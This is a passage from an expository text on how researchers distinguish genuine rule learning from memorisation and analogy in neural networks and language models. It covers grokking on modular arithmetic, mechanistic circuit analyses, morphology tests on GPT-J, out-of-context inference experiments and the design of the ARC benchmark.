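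Zahavy concludes that current language models cannot make such a leap. The shortage of data is a good reason to doubt that they could find the theory by fitting observations, but it doesn't show that they could never invent one. A failure by one of these historical models is also weak evidence about larger models, because the historical ones are small and learn from badly scanned text. For talkie, Levine and colleagues found that training on raw scans was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions.

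### Why discoveries look predictable afterwards

People who know how a story ended tend to think they could have predicted it. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

The designer of a historical test has the same problem when choosing the question. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations, most of which did not lead to a revolution. Suppose there were 50, each with 20 plausible explanations. Someone who picked an observation and an explanation at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the photon. If the test question is to explain the photoelectric effect, the chance rises to 1 in 20, because the designer has already picked the right observation.

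Hindsight also affects the marking. "Many independent pulses" sounds like a discovery to a judge who knows about photons, but a physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it to the model's other suggestions. If a model produces a phrase like this by luck once in 100 answers, a researcher who reads 200 answers has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

Testers could reduce this problem by publishing every answer and including false leads among the questions. One such false lead is N-rays, a new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 but that turned out not to exist. If a model with a 1900 cut-off proposes equally bold new physics for N-rays and for the photoelectric effect, it has not identified which observation matters.

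## Small networks trained on part of a rule's table

When a small network is trained on part of a rule's complete table, researchers can list every possible question, check everything the network was trained on, and follow how it reaches its answers, none of which is possible with most benchmarks. One popular rule is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

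The table has 12,769 cells. If a researcher trains the network on 30% of them, the test can include all of the remaining 8,939 or so. Testing the whole table would reveal even rare mistakes, whereas a random test missed another model's errors on long carries. The network also starts with random weights and trains only on that 30%, so it can't have learned the test answers from the web.

### Right answers long after memorising

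In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. A learner that averages neighbouring cells would first have to work out which cells are neighbours. Swapping the two numbers, using a + b to fill in b + a, doesn't require this, but if 30% of an addition table is visible, a learner that only swaps can fill in only about 30% of the blanks.

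One of the tables was division modulo 97, where 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table. It got nearly all the visible cells right within 1,000 training steps, but made almost no progress on the hidden cells until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late success *grokking*.

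The delay depends on how much of the table the network sees. Another of their tables gives the result of combining any two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. When the network saw 25–30% of this table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to learn the hidden cells by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. The time needed to fit the visible cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

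For addition modulo 113, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found three outcomes:

| Share of the table shown | Result on the hidden cells |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | Not learned within 40,000 passes through the visible data |
| 30% to 50% | Learned long after the visible cells |
| 60% or more | Learned without a delay |

These thresholds do not carry over to other tables. With modulus 401, the network learned the hidden cells immediately when trained on 20% of the table. With 10% it never learned them, even though that is about 16,000 sums, four times the 3,830 that were enough with modulus 113.

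The network needs an inductive bias to fill in the hidden cells, and part of that bias comes from *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each training step. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned the hidden cells without weight decay or a similar restraint. The division network learned them without weight decay, perhaps because it trained for much longer. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) aims to skip the memorising phase by building a stronger bias into the network, for example by forcing it to treat the two numbers alike, which gives it part of the rule in advance.

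The bias doesn't suit every rule. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks never learned to predict the hidden cells, even when trained on 95% of the table. Someone who knows the formula could work out every hidden cell with a little arithmetic.

The delay is not a sign that a network has found a rule. The addition networks that saw 60% of the table had no delay, yet they learned the same procedure as the networks that succeeded late. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found delayed success in models as simple as linear regression. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and removed it on tables like these.

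### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table. The network represents the numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation, just as moving three hours past ten o'clock on a clock face gives one o'clock.

The network starts by converting each number $a$ into an angle $wa$ and storing the angle's cosine and sine. It does this on five circles at once, with

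$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

On the circle with $k = 14$, for example, going from one number to the next means moving 14/113 of a turn.

It then combines the two numbers with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A full turn changes nothing, so the network does not need a separate step to subtract 113 when the sum is too large.

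Next, it compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This equals 1 if $c$ is the right answer and is smaller for every other $c$. The network then adds the values from the five circles and outputs the $c$ with the highest total.

One circle would be enough if the network could calculate exactly, but the right answer would beat the closest wrong one by a tiny margin. On the circle with $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. On the circle with $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

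The evidence for this description is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its loss on the hidden cells (a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. Removing the five frequencies from the output left the network no better than chance, while removing everything else improved its performance. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same procedure with three or four circles each and different frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar structure in an image generator that takes pictures as inputs.

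### A procedure that the score missed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final procedure, they looked for it earlier in training. The network memorised the visible cells in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the trigonometric procedure, while its loss on the hidden cells stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised, and its answers for the hidden cells suddenly became correct.

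By pass 9,000, much of the procedure was already in place, but the network still failed on the hidden cells because the memorised material had more effect on its output. A tester who scored it then might have concluded that it had only memorised. When the researchers kept only the five final frequencies and discarded the rest of the output, the loss on the hidden cells began to fall well before the ordinary loss did. A network can therefore get a low held-out score even when it has partly learned the rule. Nobody could have filtered the output this way during training, because that requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using.

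### Midpoints instead of angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures behind the same perfect accuracy. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock. The other one, the Pizza, also places the numbers on circles, but it finds the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles:

$$\text{midpoint} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right) \times \left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

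On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies towards 3. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the same line through the centre, and 8 + 10 is also 6 on a clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is closest to.

The procedure fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 and the midpoint between 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is so close to the centre that small errors can move it to the wrong line. The network deals with this by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

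| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |
| Score for answer $c$ on one circle | $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ | $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert \cos(w(a+b-c))$ |
| Score depends on the difference between the numbers | Very little | Strongly |

On one isolated circle, the Pizza formula explains 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, while the Clock formula explains only 75%. Unlike the Clock network, the Pizza network lacks working attention, the part of a transformer that lets one input control how much weight another receives. Attention makes it easy to multiply the two inputs, which the Clock requires. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point. Wider networks switched at a higher level of attention.

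Many networks used neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular arrangements of numbers, compared with 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. The cut-off for "circular" was strict, so some of the others may have been close. Still, nobody had worked out what most of these networks were doing, even though they had learned a very simple rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the apparent differences.

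Testing a network on more sums can't show whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because both procedures give the right answer for every possible input. A network that uses either one counts as having the rule. The difference matters if something disturbs the network. If only one circle remains, the Pizza network fails completely at certain differences between the two numbers, but the Clock network does not.

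### Rearranging five objects

Researchers have disagreed about which procedure the networks use for the table of 120 rearrangements. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea of rotation to other matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each rearrangement can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Rotations are a simple example, so addition on a circle is a special case. The paper proposes that the network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and compares the result with every possible answer.

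*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) uses *cosets* to explain the same kind of network. A coset is a set of rearrangements that have something in common, such as the 24 of the 120 that move the object in position 5 to position 2. If one rearrangement moves an object from position 5 to position 2 and the next moves it from 2 to 4, together they move it from 5 to 4. A network could combine such facts to work out the answer. Power and colleagues had already noticed that the output weights of one of their networks grouped the rearrangements into cosets.

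The two accounts are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. Each rearrangement of the five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of 0s and 1s that shows where each object goes. Multiplying two grids combines their rearrangements, as the matrix account requires, but each entry in a grid also shows whether the rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Weights that fit one account may therefore also fit the other. A better test is to change part of the network and check which account predicts the resulting errors.

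*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on a random 40% of this table and tests it on the other 8,640 cells. It argues that the network can generalise only by learning the composition rule, because the hidden cells contain only new combinations of rearrangements that appeared in training. A perfect score shows that the network can combine any two rearrangements correctly. But a network could achieve that score either by multiplying matrices or by tracking cosets, so the score cannot settle the dispute over which method it uses.

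### A masked entry in a parity rule

In all of these experiments, the visible table entries contain no direct evidence about any particular hidden entry. Gray (in a single-author preprint) hid one entry of a rule's table but left its consequences visible. The rule governs a *cellular automaton*, in this case a ring of 101 cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together. Each cell's new value is the parity of its own value and its two neighbours' values, so the table has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray removed the answer for one pattern from the training signal wherever that pattern occurred. The network had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next.

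Suppose Gray masks the answer for 111, and a row contains 01110. After one step, the visible entries for 011 and 110 give 0 on both sides of the middle cell, whose value $x$ is masked. One step later, the middle cell depends on 0, $x$, 0, and becomes 0 if $x$ is 0 and 1 if $x$ is 1. The training data show a 1 there, so $x$ must be 1.

This assumes only that the same rule applies everywhere and at every step. The second step therefore eliminates "exactly one bit is 1", the rival rule that fitted all seven visible entries of the earlier table. Gray checked this with a program that solves the parity equations. The program could determine none of the roughly 12.5 masked cells per row after one step, and all of them after two.

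Predicting a pattern's label from similar patterns gives the wrong answer, as in any parity table. Gray proves this for nearest-neighbour votes, Gaussian processes and random forests applied to the raw patterns.

| Rule and masked patterns | Training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on masked cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1 of 8 | 50 epochs, each pattern in turn | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Parity, 1 of 8 | 220 epochs, the six patterns that had failed | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
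| Rule D, 8 of 32 | Predictions passed on as probabilities | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 | Predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 | One step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

For the parity rule, Gray counts a run as successful if the network gets at least 70% of the masked cells right, so a successful network may not have learned the exact rule. All eight early successes came from the patterns 010 and 101. With longer training, every run recovered 001, 011, 100 and 110, but only three of ten recovered 000 and four of ten 111.

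A masked entry has only two possible answers, so a network could also get it right by luck. But a general preference for 0 or 1 can't explain these results, because the right answer is 1 for two of the four patterns that every run recovered and 0 for the other two. For Rule D, a more complicated rule that uses five cells, always giving the most common answer to the masked patterns would score 62.5%, so the networks that predicted only one step had learned almost nothing about those patterns. This control is good evidence that the information comes from the later steps, but the proof about similarity does not cover Rule D.

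Gray also writes that on two parity patterns some networks settled on a "consistent alternative rule", and describes some patterns as underdetermined. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the finding that two steps determine every masked cell. The discrepancy may arise because the networks pass on probabilities, whereas the program uses exact 0s and 1s. A network could output 0.8 for a masked cell and learn to treat 0.8 as 0 at the next step. Its later predictions would then be right even though its entry for the masked cell was wrong.

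### Whether the masked entry was unseen

The network never received the masked answer, but its errors there caused errors in later cells, which training corrected. Strictly speaking, this is leakage, though Gray put it there on purpose. A crossword solver can similarly use the crossing letters to work out a word whose clue is missing.

The experiment shows that some transformers can work out an answer from its consequences when comparing inputs would give the wrong one. This refutes the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity to their training examples. It does not show that a network can guess an entry when the data contain no information about it. Gray found that random forests could read the right answer from the network's final layer 94–100% of the time, so a defender of the similarity claim might reply that the network learned an internal representation in which similar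 patterns do have the same answer. But random forests failed completely on the raw patterns, so the network had to compute that representation.

Gray also examined two networks that got every masked cell right. Disabling the second layer reduced their accuracy on those cells to zero, and the parity could be read out only after that layer, which shows where the networks compute it. Gray's other evidence, a polynomial that fits the network's answers and has the form of parity, adds less. The polynomial has eight adjustable terms for eight patterns, so it could fit any table exactly and only restates the network's answers.

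A second experiment used ordinary step-by-step prediction of text. A small transformer was given numbers produced by two operations in a row, such as AND followed by a shift, and had to identify the operations and apply them to a new number. The seven operations made 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld one pair at a time. The transformer averaged 41.8% accuracy on the withheld pairs, compared with 4.3% for the best method based on similarity. On the four pairs Gray studied in detail, its accuracy fell by roughly half when it had to name the operations without writing out the intermediate results.

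Here, the network had seen each operation in other pairs, so the test is closer to SCAN's "jump twice" than to a missing table entry. A simple program that reconstructed each operation's table from the training examples and then tried all the pairs scored 99–100% on the seven pairs for which Gray lists results. The training data therefore contained almost everything needed, but the transformer used less than half of it.

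### What inspection adds, and where it stops

Inspecting a network can reveal which inputs its procedure handles badly, as with the Pizza's opposite numbers, and can reveal a rule before the score does. But the result depends on the tools. Researchers who examined networks that had learned multiplication modulo a prime found a mixture of all frequencies, which seemed much messier than what networks learn for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their places in this list, 2 + 4 = 6, and read off the sixth entry, 1. This order turns multiplication into addition on a circle, and the network's weights then show only a few frequencies, as they do for addition.

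Researchers can also easily credit the wrong part of a network for its answers. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a router sends each input to one of several modules, called experts. They built a model that always gives the right answer and always picks the expert labelled with the right operation. The answer did not change when they forced the model to use a different expert, and only such an intervention could show that the labelled expert was not responsible for the answer.

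These methods do not yet carry over easily to large models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on one task, and they note that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) states that it remains challenging to explain fully how language models do even modular addition. The small experiments also rely on a complete table. Nanda and colleagues could compare their formula with the network on all 12,769 sums, but nobody can list every input to a language model. An explanation of how such a model adds might hold for every sum researchers try but fail on others.

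## Telling a rule from analogy in language models

Psychologists can't trace the steps in a child's mind the way researchers traced a small network's addition, so they infer from people's answers whether those people follow a rule. They must choose the test items carefully to do this, and researchers now use the same methods on large language models.

### Invented words

In 1958, Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of a creature and called it a "wug". She then showed them two of the creatures and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two...". About nine in ten said "wugs". They had never heard that word, so they could not have memorised it.

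The children could still have formed "wugs" by analogy, which is the linguists' word for interpolation. A child who doesn't know the rule of adding an "s" might notice that "wug" sounds like "bug", imitate "bugs", and give the same answer as a child who does.

Berko also found that about nine in ten children knew the plural "glasses", but only about a third could form "tasses" from the invented word "tass", so many of them had probably memorised "glasses". For the invented verb "gling", the usual rule gives the past tense "glinged", whereas analogy with "sing" and "ring" gives "glang" or "glung". Most of the adults she tested chose one of the forms based on analogy, but almost none of the children did. The answer to "gling" is therefore evidence of whether someone used the usual rule or analogy, although a narrow rule for verbs ending in "-ing" would also produce "glang".

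### Strings from an invented grammar

In 1967, Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters generated from a small artificial grammar, which determined which letters could come next at each point. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings, half of which broke the rules, followed them too. They judged about 79% correctly but could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the structure of the grammar.

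Critics replied that people could do this by remembering fragments. Suppose the strings use five letters, and each letter can follow only two of the five and precede only two. The experimenter makes a bad string by replacing a letter in the middle with one of the other four. Only one of those four can follow the previous letter, and only one can precede the next. If the two conditions are independent, the bad string contains only permitted pairs about 1 time in 16. Someone who remembers the permitted pairs would therefore catch about 94% of the bad strings without knowing anything about longer patterns.

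In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the permitted pairs of letters judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

Lee Brooks and John Vokey then varied grammar and similarity separately. Some of their test strings followed the grammar but did not closely resemble any string that people had studied. Others broke the grammar but differed from a studied string by only one letter. Someone who relies on the grammar should accept the first kind and reject the second, while someone who relies on similarity should do the opposite. People's judgements depended on both grammar and similarity. Reber's score could not have shown this, because a test can distinguish a rule from analogy only if it includes items for which the two lead to different answers.

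### Invented adjectives

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) looked for such items in English nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity" (availability), and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness). Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. They tested GPT-J, a language model from 2021, because its training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the training text.

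They then fitted two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the same training text. The rule model compares adjectives that form their nouns in the same way and turns what they have in common into a rule, such as "after -tive, use -ity". It scores each rule by how often the rule holds and applies the highest-scoring one that fits the new adjective.

The analogy model forms no rules. It stores every adjective and adds up the new adjective's similarity to all those that take "-ness", and then to all those that take "-ity". The larger total wins. If $s(x,j)$ is the similarity between the new adjective $x$ and a stored adjective $j$, the total for "-ness" is

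$$\text{support}(\text{-ness}) = \sum_{j\ \text{takes -ness}} n_j\, s(x,j)$$

The weight $n_j$ can be 1 for every noun, so that the model counts distinct nouns, or *types*. It can also be the number of times the noun occurs in the training text, so that the model counts occurrences, or *tokens*. The rule model has a type version and a token version too.

The table shows how often each simple model chose the same noun as GPT-J. GPT-J's choice is the noun to which it assigns the higher probability, and Hofmann and colleagues averaged the results over 12 prompts.

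| Ending | More common noun in the training text | Rule model, types | Rule model, tokens | Analogy model, types | Analogy model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | -ity (91%) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | -ness (100%) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | -ity (65%) | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | -ness (64%) | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings can't distinguish the two explanations, because every version of both models always chooses "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". Many earlier studies of grammar in language models had this problem. They tested patterns such as subject-verb agreement, which are so regular that a rule and analogy predict the same answers.

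On the variable endings, the simple models predicted the same ending for only 54% of the words. They disagreed on "pepulative", for example. The rule model predicted "-ity" because that is the most reliable choice after "-tive". Most adjectives ending in "-lative" also take "-ity" (88 compared with 27). But some of the words most similar to "pepulative" have very common nouns in "-ness". For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy model that counts tokens therefore predicted "-ness", and so did GPT-J.

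The results on invented words don't fully support Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy and not by rules. Compared with the better rule model for each ending, the analogy model that counts tokens matched GPT-J on about one more word in 50 for "-ive", which was not a statistically significant difference, and about two more in 50 for "-ous". The analogy model that counts types did worse than both rule models on both endings, so using analogy does not by itself make a model match GPT-J better. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten.

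### Frequency as evidence of memory

A further test used real words for which the training text contains only one of the two possible nouns. Hofmann and colleagues argue that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by a rule, it would not need to store them, and its preference for the correct noun should be equally strong for rare and common nouns. But for every ending, including the most regular, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most 10 times. The difference was larger for endings whose nouns vary more, as an analogy model predicts.

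This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual nouns, but it could have learned a rule as well. People who know how to add still answer 2 + 2 faster than 37 + 48. Training also rewards a language model for predicting common words, so we should expect frequency to affect its confidence whether or not it has learned a rule. The frequency test counts against the theory that regular forms come only from a rule, but we still need invented words to find out what the model does when it can't have memorized the answer.

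The researchers also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. For the variable endings, the analogy model that counts types matched the majority's choices best.

| Ending | Analogy model, types | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -ive | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 50% | 40% |

People seem to care how many different words follow a pattern, while the language models are influenced by how often each word occurs. GPT-4 agreed with people less often than chance. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently. "Cormasive" has no correct answer, so these scores measure how closely the models resemble people, not whether they found a rule.

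### Analogy without shared words, and partial rules

A language model could also draw an analogy between sentences. If it did this by matching words, the training texts with the most influence on its grammar should share many words with the test sentences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) estimates which training texts most affected a model's preference for grammatical sentences. For each grammatical pattern, most of the 60,000 most influential texts were indirect evidence, meaning they did not contain the pattern. These texts were only 1.15 to 1.33 times as similar in vocabulary to the test sentences as random texts were, so shared vocabulary does not explain their influence. This is evidence against word matching, the simplest kind of analogy, but the model might still compare sentences by structure or meaning.

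A model could also use many partial rules, each of which works for some inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general algorithm. In the paper's own experiment on a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained further on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers were easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of their sum, which column addition computes as one of its steps, was almost absent. Such a result depends on how the activity is read, as the case of multiplication modulo a prime showed.

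### Facts spread over many documents

An answer can also be informative if the question is unlike anything in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they trained existing models further on new examples. Each example was a separate observation that depended on a hidden fact. They then asked the models about the fact itself, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer.

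| Task | Training examples | Question | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities | Which city is it? | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How often does it land heads? | Low accuracy, but above the baseline |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a named function | What is its definition? | Right for most simple functions |
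| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions | Which two functions? | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden bits are odd or even | What is each bit? | 80% probability on the right value |

In the Locations task, City 50337 was Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't find the answer from a nearby one. The model predicted distances to other faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. It could also use the hidden fact to choose a food eaten in the unknown city, giving the right answer an average probability of 57% on a list that included foods from neighbouring countries.

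In the Parity task, observations can together determine a fact that none of them contains. Suppose there are four hidden bits, and the training data show whether the sum of every three is odd or even. Adding all four sums counts each bit three times, which has the same parity as counting it once, so the result is the parity of all four bits. Comparing this with the sum that leaves out one bit gives the value of that bit.

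In the Functions task, an ordinary test of inputs and outputs would have been nearly useless. The inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98, and each function appeared with each input about 13 times in training, so a model could have stored every answer. Writing a definition such as "x + 14" is better evidence that a model learned the rule, because no training example contained a definition. The models could also work backwards from an output to the input. Earlier research had found that models trained on facts in one order often fail when asked for them in the other, so this ability makes it less likely that the models were looking up stored pairs.

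A model might write "x + 14" by luck because functions of that kind are common. To check this, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same definition when asked about the other functions. A model that picked one of the 19 functions at random would be right 1 time in 19. The trained models did better than this kind of baseline.

The models were much less reliable on harder problems. They often failed to define functions that combined multiplication and addition, and they exceeded the baseline by only 6% when asked to apply one function after another. In the mixture task, they learned to predict the training examples almost perfectly but were poor at choosing the two functions from a list. Their predictions on similar examples would therefore have been weak evidence of whether they could identify the rule.

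GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which the researchers tried both. On three of them (coins, mixtures and parity), an ordinary held-out test would not have shown the improvement, because GPT-4 was no better at predicting held-out examples of the kind used in training.

### How far the inference goes

The models probably worked out most of these facts during fine-tuning. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on locations, coins and parity, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have merely recalled examples and combined them when asked. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, which used thousands of relevant examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt helped little or not at all. The researchers also did not let the model write out its reasoning, which might have helped.

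The models also relied on earlier training. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what "x + 14" means, so it only had to pick a familiar city or function. The researchers partly addressed this by testing functions that are rarer in ordinary text, such as x + 883, and the models still did well. This shows that the models could find an unfamiliar number within a familiar kind of rule, but not that they could discover a new kind of rule.

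The basic result has some support from other models and tasks. Treutlein and colleagues got similar results on parity with Llama 3, whose weights are public. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts both their work and a study by Betley and colleagues as examples of models finding a common pattern in training data. In the Betley study, models that had learned a behaviour from examples could describe it when asked. But Treutlein and colleagues warned that their results varied between runs and depended on the wording of the question. They also doubted that the models of 2024, which are now old, could do the same with more complex facts.

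They also used datasets that contained little except evidence about the hidden facts, whereas ordinary training text is much more varied. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses a more realistic mixture, in which invented facts make up only about 2–4% of the text. It teaches a model that one made-up creature has a certain property and leaves out whether another creature in the same category has it. This tests analogy rather than a rule, because the training facts do not determine whether the second creature has the property.

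### Relearning sums after false ones

Testers can also compare a model's answers to items it saw in training with its answers to items it didn't. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test using the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, but reports no results.

A small language model trains on the correct answers to all 81 sums, then on one fixed wrong answer for each, and finally on the correct answers to 57 of them. If it also recovers the 24 withheld answers, Marques and colleagues interpret this as relearning arithmetic, whereas a model that recovers only the 57 has relearned just those answers.

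That interpretation is doubtful because the model had already trained on the correct answers to the 24 withheld sums. The false answers may have suppressed those memorized answers without erasing them, and training on the other 57 sums might bring them back. Swapping the two numbers would also give the model the answers to many of the withheld sums, because on average about 15 of the 24 have their swapped version among the 57.

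The toolkit's conditional rule avoids both problems. The model has to add 18 to the sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. So 5 + 3 gives 26, but 3 + 5 gives 17. A model that copies the answer from the swapped sum will be wrong, and so will a model that falls back on the correct sum it learned earlier. To measure how well a model can score by luck and memory, the testers train another copy on the same answers shuffled among the sums, so that there is no rule to find. If a false answer happens to match the conditional rule, the testers leave that sum out of the held-out score for any model that started from the false answers.

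However, the test has only 24 withheld items. Even if a model got all of them right, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would extend down to 86%. The toolkit also uses only one random split in each run, so a result could depend on which sums it withheld.

### A rule for names

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, replacing some of the text with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They then compared how strongly the models preferred the right name over the repeated one for names from the added sentences and for names that never appeared in those sentences.

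| Share of training sequences replaced | Names from the added sentences | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.7% | 28.3% |
| 5% | 100% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 100% | 75.7% |

A random choice between the two names would be right 50% of the time. Without the added sentences, the model did much worse because it tended to prefer the repeated name. "Choose the repeated name" and "choose the name that appears once" give different answers on every item, so a score far below 50% is evidence that the model favors the repeated name rather than guessing.

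All three models that saw the added sentences got a perfect score on the names in them, but they differed on other names, where the model with the highest rate of added sentences did worst. There were only 4,000 different added sentences, so each appeared about 16 times at the lowest rate and 96 times at the highest. More repetition may have led the model to memorise particular names, though it also saw less ordinary text. Each rate had only one main run, so the exact differences may partly be due to chance.

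Success on the new names shows that the models could choose a name they had not seen in an added sentence. But Dahiya and Blondin used the same sentence patterns in training and testing, so a model could have learned where to find the right name in those patterns without learning a rule that works in other sentences.

They also looked inside Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many points in training. Early in training, a version with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 32% of the time, because some of its components copied the repeated name. These components received information about the name's first appearance. When the researchers replaced it with information about another name, the components supported that name instead. The copying therefore worked with different names, as a rule does, but it was the wrong rule for the task.

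## Inferring a rule from a few examples

A model that learns a rule in training may see thousands of examples of it. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published a test that gives only a few. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows some pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then receives one more grid and has to produce the grid that the rule turns it into. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

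### Missing grids and private puzzles

Each puzzle is a small held-out test, with the example pairs as visible data and the missing grid as the held-out item. Chollet also withheld whole puzzles, publishing 800 of the original 1,000 and keeping the other 200 private so that nobody could train a model on them.

Keeping the puzzles private protects against leakage, but a solver can still get the right answer through a shortcut within a puzzle, because the scorers check only the final grid.

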